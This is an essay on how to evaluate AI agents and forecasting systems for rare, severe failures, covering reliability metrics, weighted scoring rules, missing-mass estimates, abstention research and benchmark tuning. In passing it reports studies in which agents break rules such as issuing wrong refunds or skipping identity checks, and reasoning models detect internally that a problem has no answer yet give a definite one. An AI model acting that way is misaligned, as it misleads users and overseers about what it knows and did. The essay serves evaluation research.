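In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents on 12 measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks such as web research and one with 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times.

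For consistency, they compared the results, actions and costs of the five attempts. If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is informative only alongside accuracy. For robustness, they reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and injected faults into a fifth of the agent's calls to outside tools, then divided accuracy under each disturbance by normal accuracy. For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how likely it was to have succeeded, then averaged the squared difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they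 actually believe.

Only the safety measure takes account of severity. A language model read the record of each attempt, looked for broken rules such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated how serious they were. The score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the most serious violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. An agent that did something disastrous on 1% of tasks would score 0.99, the same as one that made a minor mistake on 4%. Rabanser and colleagues call violations "a *tail phenomenon*", treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint, and keep safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide poor safety. But the safety score is still an average.

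Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. Agents often failed on a repeat of a task they had already solved, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools, but several did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate better. On the general tasks, though, their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones noticeably better than before, and in some of the latest models it did so less well.

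The most recent models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks are too few to estimate the rate of rare disasters well. Even if an agent committed no serious violation on any of them, its true rate could still be roughly 11% by the rule of three. The newest models tested date from April and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge has reliability problems of its own. They also didn't compare error rates at different levels of stakes, so their results don't show whether agents err more when more is at risk.

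### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people tend to judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this favours those who always predict disaster. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. One forecaster reported the knowable part exactly. Another always forecast zero, the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", added 2.5 to the skilled forecast every time.

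| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist did best on extreme outcomes, even though it was by far the worst forecaster overall. An outcome is usually extreme because its unpredictable part was large, so even the best possible forecast falls short of it. When the outcome was 2, the skilled forecasts averaged about 0.67 and the extremist's averaged about 3.17, which is slightly closer to 2.

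A triage chatbot that told everybody to go to the emergency room would score 100% on the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test that had a single right answer, whereas the real system scored 48%. The error rate on emergencies is therefore a fair measure only when it is reported with the rate of needless emergency visits.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing cases based on something known beforehand. For example, they can look at all trips that began while a fire warning was in force, because an honest forecast is still the best one for that group. Looking only at trips that ended in disaster rewards the extremist. Lerch and colleagues likewise consider it safe to group cases by the forecast, but not by the outcome.

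Giving disasters extra weight instead of selecting them is a milder version of the same mistake. If a forecaster believes that outcomes have a density *g*(*y*), and the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome, the best density to report is no longer *g* but

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance of an evacuation tonight, and the evaluator counts evacuation nights 100 times as heavily as other nights. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by announcing a probability of about 50%, which is 100 × 0.01 / (100 × 0.01 + 0.99). If only evacuation nights count, the best forecast is 100%.

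### Weighting the threshold instead of the outcome

The remedy is to score every case, but only on the part of the forecast that concerns extremes. A full probability forecast gives, for every value *z*, the probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome will be *z* or less. Once the outcome *y* is known, that statement turns out true or false. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) squares the gap between the probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, and adds up the squares over all values of *z*. The threshold-weighted version multiplies each square by a weight:

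$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Lower scores are better. The evaluator decides in advance how the weight *w* depends on the threshold *z*, so the weight does not depend on the outcome. To focus on outcomes above some level *r*, the evaluator sets *w* to 1 for thresholds at or above *r* and to 0 for those below it. According to *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024), this is the same as raising every value below *r* to *r* in both the forecast and the outcome, then applying the ordinary score.

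Suppose an evaluator cares only about traffic delays of more than 60 minutes. A jam causes a delay of exactly 120 minutes on one night in ten, and the delay is under 60 minutes on the other nights. A forecaster who gives the jam a probability *q* scores 60*q*² on a night without a jam and 60(1 − *q*)² on a night with one.

| Stated probability of a jam | Average score, all nights | Average score, jam nights only |
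|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 60 |
| 10% (the true figure) | 5.4 | 48.6 |
| 100% | 54 | 0 |

The honest forecaster beats the alarmist when every night is scored, because each false alarm then counts against the alarmist. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a threshold-weighted score again ranked the skilled forecaster first, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist (lower is better).

The same problem appeared in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Scoring only the quarters with the weakest growth, about a tenth of the total, put the best overall of four models behind a simpler one. When only the quarters with the highest inflation counted, all four models seemed to forecast inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense. Threshold-weighted scores mostly restored the original ranking.

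Weather researchers now use such scores on AI models. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) applies one to rainfall and cites earlier work that used a threshold-weighted error and found that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did. Because many AI weather models give a single number instead of probabilities, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each number into a probability forecast before scoring it.

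The conversion removes biases that come from how developers trained each model, but it also removes the model's own systematic errors. A model that always forecast record heat three degrees too low could still score well, even though people who act on the raw forecast would get the wrong temperature. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) acknowledges that the resulting score measures only potential ability.

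### Why scores can't identify the far tail

A threshold-weighted score can compare forecasts above a chosen level, but it can't establish how fat the tail is beyond every level. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if some score makes reporting its true value the best strategy. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and the median through absolute error. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, found that certain features of the tail are not elicitable. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) draws the practical lesson that two forecasts can have nearly equal expected scores and very different tails.

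Suppose nearly every error causes a loss of one unit, but one in 100,000 causes a loss of at least a million, with losses above that following a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1. The rare errors raise the average loss from 1 to about 111 units. One forecaster describes this distribution exactly, and another predicts that every error causes a loss of one unit. Both have an expected CRPS of about 110, and the first forecaster's is better by only 0.00018. Scoring only the range above a million units doesn't help, because the lead is then 0.00008 out of about 100.

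The gap is small because the score squares differences in probability. The second forecaster is wrong by one part in 100,000 at each threshold, which becomes one part in ten billion when squared. The losses also make the average score vary widely from one test to the next. If the rare errors were even rarer, the gap would shrink further but the tail index would stay the same, so no fixed lead in the score can guarantee that a forecaster has the tail right.

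This limit applies to what happens beyond all thresholds, so an evaluator with enough cases can still check a specific claim, such as a 2% chance of losing more than a million units. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) develops checks on whether forecasts of extremes are reliable, and shows that a forecast can pass the usual calibration tests but fail these.

### Noise, disputed weights and tuning to the test

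Scores that focus on the tail rely on fewer cases. In a random test of 10,000 trips, the original app makes three crisis errors on average, and three errors give a measured CVaR of 301 at the 1% level. In about 5% of such tests it makes none, and its measured CVaR is about 1. With six crisis errors it would be about 601.

Threshold-weighted scores have a further weakness when no extreme case occurs. If the two-hour jam came on one night in 1,000, a year of testing would have a 69% chance of containing none, and in such a year a forecaster who denied that jams were possible would get the best score. Lerch and colleagues found this problem in simulated tests with 100 observations. When the true distribution had a fat tail, raising the threshold made the tests more likely to favour the thin-tailed forecast by mistake. They concluded that weighted scores have rather limited benefits for telling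 good forecasts from bad ones, and that ordinary scores often do about as well.

More data can reduce the noise, but it won't settle what the weights should be. Azhir and colleagues ask who decides that giant cell myocarditis deserves a *λ* of 10 and another rare disease a *λ* of 2. A hospital that specialises in rare heart disease could reasonably choose a higher figure than a community hospital. Azhir and colleagues propose that panels of doctors, patients, economists and ethicists set the weights, publish their reasons and revise them regularly. They would also put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a weight near zero. As a simpler check, an evaluator could also try several plausible sets of weights, and if one system comes out ahead under all of them, the panel doesn't need to agree on a single set.

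Developers can also train a system on the same kind of score that evaluators use. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) does this for extremes by combining weighted and unweighted scores. Training on the weighted score alone would do little to improve a model's forecasts for ordinary days, because that score leaves out routine errors, as CVaR does. A score that starts at 60 minutes, for example, gives forecasts of five and 50 minutes the same result.

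Tuning does more damage when the severe cases form a fixed list. If a developer knows that a triage test contains stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it can make its chatbot handle those four, and the score will rise even if the chatbot still gives the wrong advice about a worsening asthma attack. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. They want benchmarks that generate new variations of each task instead of reusing a fixed set. New variations would keep a developer from tuning a navigation app to a particular evacuation, but it could still tune the app to wildfires in general.

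## Whether any test can cover a crisis without precedent

A general objection to tail-weighted evaluation is that evaluators can give extra weight only to cases somebody has thought of, so no weighting covers a truly novel crisis. A developer that tunes its navigation app to wildfires, for example, is well prepared for the next wildfire, but the tuning may be useless in a disaster nobody anticipated.

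Both premises are open to doubt, although the conclusion follows from them. An evaluator can weight a whole category of events without imagining each one. A crisis that surprises everybody may still resemble earlier crises in the ways that cause a system to make errors.

### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are either all yellow or all black. The chance of drawing a red ball is one in three, but nobody can calculate the chance of drawing a yellow one without knowing how the urn was filled. This is Knightian uncertainty, although the person drawing knows which colours are possible. An "unknown unknown" would be a colour that person didn't know the urn could contain.

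Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the most severe financial crises are unknown unknowns. They call it "almost axiomatic" that such crises unfold in unexpected ways, because the authorities would otherwise have taken precautions. But that follows only if authorities act on every danger they foresee. They may not, since, as Danielsson and Uthemann also point out, spending a lot of money on a danger that may be decades away is hard to justify, and lobbyists can influence regulation. Some crises probably happen even though people saw them coming, and a test could include these.

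Another part of the paper supports the objection better. A test needs right answers, but in a severe financial crisis people decide what they want during the crisis itself. Governments may change or suspend laws that block a rescue, as Switzerland did for Credit Suisse. Political leaders take charge because nobody else has the legitimacy to redistribute so much money. Even an evaluator who had guessed the crisis in advance might not know which advice to mark as correct. This is less of a problem for a navigation app, since the aim of getting everyone out alive stays the same.

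### New in detail, familiar in cause

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that financial crises have the same underlying causes and differ only in detail. Those causes are heavy borrowing, frightened investors who all want the assets that are easiest to sell, and a system so opaque that nobody knows whom to trust.

Whether a crisis has a precedent depends on how detailed the description is. No two evacuations are identical, but every disaster has a precedent if it is described only as something going wrong. For a test, a difference between crises matters only if it changes the right answer. An app that plans routes from live reports of open roads may face the same problem in a fire, a flood and a chemical leak, even in a town that has never had a leak. But if drivers have to stay upwind of the leak and the app has no data on wind, the leak is a new problem.

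Danielsson and Uthemann think the shared causes are too abstract to help regulators much. In 2008, a regulator would have needed to know that banks were keeping particular slices of repackaged mortgage debt and modeling their risk extremely poorly. Yet one of Danielsson and Uthemann's own examples suggests that some remedies carry over between crises. Walter Bagehot developed the idea of the central bank as lender of last resort from studying the crisis of 1866, and central banks still use it.

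Evaluators can also generate events that nobody has seen. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would make it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which usually means stronger winds. They found similar storms by altering four other Atlantic hurricanes.

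An evaluator could put such storms in a test and give them any weight. But the method can produce only storms that the weather model can simulate, and Hakim and Agrawal steered it towards a disaster that had already happened. The method also doesn't estimate how often such a storm would occur, so the evaluator would have to use judgment to set its weight.

### The chance of an unseen kind

Evaluators can estimate how often cases of a kind missing from their records will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a developer has a log of 10,000 independent road incidents, sorted into kinds such as crashes, floods and burst water mains. Twelve of those kinds occurred exactly once. If *n* is the number of incidents and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident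 is of an unseen kind is

$$G = \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{12}{10{,}000} = 0.12\%$$

We can see why by removing one incident from the log and checking whether the other 9,999 include another of its kind. If they don't, that incident would have come as a surprise. Doing this for every incident gives 12 surprises out of 10,000. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate this way, as an average of leave-one-out checks.

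The algebra agrees. If kind *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the chance that it occurs exactly once in *n* incidents is *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

This is also the expected missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds of incident that do not appear in a log of *n* − 1 incidents.

Software testers use the estimate for fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to look for faults. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the software as a new species. In this framework, an input that reveals a new vulnerability also discovers a new species, so the chance that the next input discovers a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the bound is useful even after a test that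 finds no errors.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a general result that, for any distribution, the probability of the missing mass exceeding its expected value by more than *ε* is at most *e*^(−*nε*²). With *n* = 10,000 incidents, this bound still allows up to a 5% chance of an excess above about 1.7 percentage points, 14 times the estimate. The actual error is often much smaller. But according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can keep its error small relative to the missing mass without assumptions about the distribution.

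The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the incidents. It is higher if a flood on each street counts as its own kind than if all floods count as one, because more kinds will have occurred only once. The version for metric spaces uses distances instead of kinds and treats a case as new if it is far enough from every earlier one, but someone still has to choose the minimum distance.

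None of this measures severity. If the unseen kinds are like street parties, with one unit at stake, they add at most 0.0012 units of expected harm per incident. If they are all as bad as a dam failure, with a million units at stake, they could add 1,200. The log would be the same in both cases. The log can't help rank the dangers either, because, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes, results on the missing mass apply to the total probability of everything unseen and not to any single event.

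The estimate also assumes that the next incident comes from the same mix as those in the log. A log that ended before electric cars existed would contain no fires from their batteries, and its one-off incidents would poorly predict how often new kinds appeared afterwards.

### Leaving a crisis out, or building one

A team with records of several crises can test how a system would have handled each one if it had not seen that crisis before. The team trains the system on all the crises but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each crisis. A random split would put days from the same crisis in both the training data and the test data, which would make the test too easy.

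*ASRI* (2026) tested an index meant to warn of crises in cryptocurrency markets, recalculating the weights of its four components each time to leave out one crisis. The index detected three of the four crises, and did equally well with weights based on theory. Before the crisis around the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the recalculated weights gave 13 days' warning and the theoretical ones eight. This result is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. *ASRI* also disclaims any skill at forecasting exact levels, because its forecasts of them were less accurate than predicting the average.

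Leaving a crisis out of the data doesn't remove what the designers know about it. People who choose an index's components after four crises are likely to choose ones that would have helped in all four. Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their training text probably includes detailed accounts of every famous crisis. To hold out 2008 properly, a developer would have to train a model only on text written before then.

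*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) suggests simulating the structure of extreme events. Its example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. The paper proposes test environments in which a system's output changes the situation it then faces, and others in which random shocks permanently alter what can happen next.

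A test of this kind for the navigation app could simulate a town where roads close and stay closed, traffic reports arrive late, and every driver follows the app. The testers would not have to specify a cause, such as a fire or a chemical leak. If the app sent everyone into the same jam, it would fail for a reason that applies to many disasters, including some nobody has imagined. Even if it passed, it might still fail in a disaster with a different structure.

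Some mathematical results suggest that this gap will never close completely. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, reviews work on systems that make one decision after another while conditions change. Write *a*ₜ for the system's decision at step *t*, *u*ₜ for the best possible decision at that step, and *ℓ*ₜ for the cost of a decision. The system's dynamic regret over *T* steps is

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\,\big]$$

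If the best decision can jump unpredictably at every step, no method can keep the average regret per step close to zero. Better guarantees depend on assuming some regularity, such as costs that change smoothly. Jin recommends exposing systems to varied disturbances to help them cope with unforeseen ones, but warns that assumptions such as smoothness may rule out surprises from the start.

Preparation can help people or AI systems in a crisis only if something about the crisis resembles what came before. This is a more careful version of the objection that no test can cover a crisis without precedent.

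### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

Evaluators can also prepare by testing how a system responds to novelty in general. The system should detect when a case is unlike its training data, lower its confidence, and then decline to answer or hand the case to someone else. This test requires a wide range of unfamiliar cases, but evaluators don't need to guess the next crisis.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a detector for unusual inputs could switch a system to a safe mode and alert a person. In 2021, such detectors still couldn't reliably flag previously unseen types of random noise as unusual in large-scale images. False alarms are also a problem because people stop responding to them. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a system monitoring all of finance for threats would raise a very large number of alarms, most of them false.

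Declining to give a definite answer is called abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. The models almost always abstained on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger models were hardly any better.

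Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often filled in the missing facts themselves, and some expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers. These results are for models from 2024 and 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

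Developers can train models to abstain more. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models abstain too little because the usual training method rewards only success, so a wild guess scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. They propose a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and *c*, a number in between, for a safe fallback such as "I don't know". A model that succeeds with probability *p* gets an average reward of *p* for attempting the task and *c* for the fallback, so it should attempt only tasks where *p* is greater than *c*.

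Standard training methods often failed to produce this behaviour. In a maze where the agent could head for the goal or for an easily reached safe square, one method almost never used the safe square when *c* was 0.1. At 0.3 and above, it soon went there every time and stopped trying to reach the goal. Training adjusts a model by comparing its good and bad attempts, and a model that always falls back produces no successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise a different quantity:

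$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\,\log\big(1 - P(\text{error})\big)$$

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which keeps pressure on the model to attempt the task. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The original model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious one must have declined at least 73%. That is a large improvement if a teacher can take over, but a much smaller one if nobody can.

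These were small models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and competition problems are hard but not unusual. A model can learn that it usually fails at a certain kind of geometry problem, but that is a different skill from recognising that a case isn't the kind it appears to be.

It may be impossible for a system to recognize a new kind of crisis from the input alone. During COVID-19, sepsis software raised spurious alerts over fevers that looked like any other fever. A detector that compared each patient with past ones might have found nothing unusual. The change was easier to see across all patients, because the share who set off the alarm more than doubled. Tests of a system's response to novelty should therefore include cases where each input looks normal and only the outcomes or the pattern across many inputs has changed.

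### Games with unknown rules

Current AI can adapt to some unfamiliar situations very well. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents it as a test of "unknown unknowns". The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The designers checked the games for overlap, and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

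The score compares the number of actions an AI needs on each level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In July a newer Anthropic model scored 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

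Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain for Sol from similar features. How well a model copes with novelty therefore depends partly on the software around it, and a result for one set-up may not hold for another.

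These scores are strong evidence that AI doesn't always fail when the rules are new. They are much weaker evidence about how it would perform in a crisis, because mistakes in the games do little harm. The game pauses while the model thinks, and the model can learn from failed attempts. A driver in a wildfire can't try three roads to find the open one. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

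The score also uses equal weights, as an average-case metric does. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions accounts for risk, because a player who takes fewer actions faces fewer hazards. But a harmless action counts the same as a fatal one, and a model gets no credit for declining to move. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matched the baseline on many levels and failed the rest completely. The first model would be far more useful in a crisis.

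A low score is more informative about safety than a high one, because a system that can't work out new rules when mistakes have no consequences is unlikely to do so when they cause harm.

Any test of novelty also becomes less reliable as developers train for it. The news site The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 and considers targeted training a plausible factor. The benchmark's designers had warned that a developer could raise its score by training on many similar games. If some did, the games were more familiar to their models in September than in March.

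### Limiting what an error can do

Even if nobody can measure how often a system will err in a crisis, its users can still limit how much harm an error does. Taleb gave this kind of advice for the fourth quadrant. A navigation app could cap the number of cars it sends down one road in an hour, regardless of its calculations. A bank could require a person's approval before its trading software sells more than a set amount in a day.

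A cap limits harm even when no probability is known, but it is more informative when combined with one. The Good-Turing estimate gave a 0.12% chance that the next road incident is of an unseen kind. If a cap guarantees that no incident can cause more than 500 units of harm, unseen kinds add at most 0.0012 × 500, or 0.6 units, to the expected harm per incident. Without the cap, the estimate would put no upper limit on this added harm. The calculation still uses an uncertain estimate and assumes that the mix of incidents does not change. The cap also has to cover the total harm from an incident, including many small losses at once.

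Users can also restrict a system to actions that somebody can undo. Jin recommends experimenting where failures are recoverable, in simulations or on a small scale, and keeping conservative controls where they aren't. A developer might release an update in one town before the rest of the country. This isn't always possible, since nobody can reverse an operation or a bank run. In those cases, a fallback such as a staffed control room or an older program helps if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

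All these limits do some harm on ordinary days. Suppose the cap on cars lengthens the average trip by six seconds, which is 0.01 units of harm if a ten-minute delay is one unit. If the cap would prevent ten million units of harm in a disaster, it is worth having as long as such disasters happen more than once in a billion trips. In a town where people make 100,000 trips a day, a billion trips take about 27 years. Nobody can measure how often such disasters happen, but judging whether they happen more than once in 27 years is easier than estimating their exact frequency. Limits in finance do more than cause delays. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that monitoring strict enough to catch every threat could sharply reduce risk-taking that benefits society.

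Limits on AI can also withhold help when people need it most. Danielsson and Uthemann write that AI could benefit the authorities most in crisis resolution because people find it so difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as evidence that even groups of people struggle with such events. No test has measured how people do in an unprecedented crisis either, so a high error rate for the AI wouldn't settle whether people or the AI should decide.

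Danielsson and Uthemann do give reasons to prefer people. A crisis meeting brings together officials with different training and private knowledge, who can borrow ideas from unrelated fields and change their goals. In 1992, Sweden's central bank came up with the idea of splitting a failing bank into a good bank and a bad one. But remembered successes like this don't show how often such meetings fail.

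A cap is also a rule written with particular situations in mind. If a fire leaves only one road open, a limit of 500 cars an hour could trap the people it was meant to protect. Somebody then needs the authority to lift the limit, and nobody will have tested that person's judgment in such a crisis.
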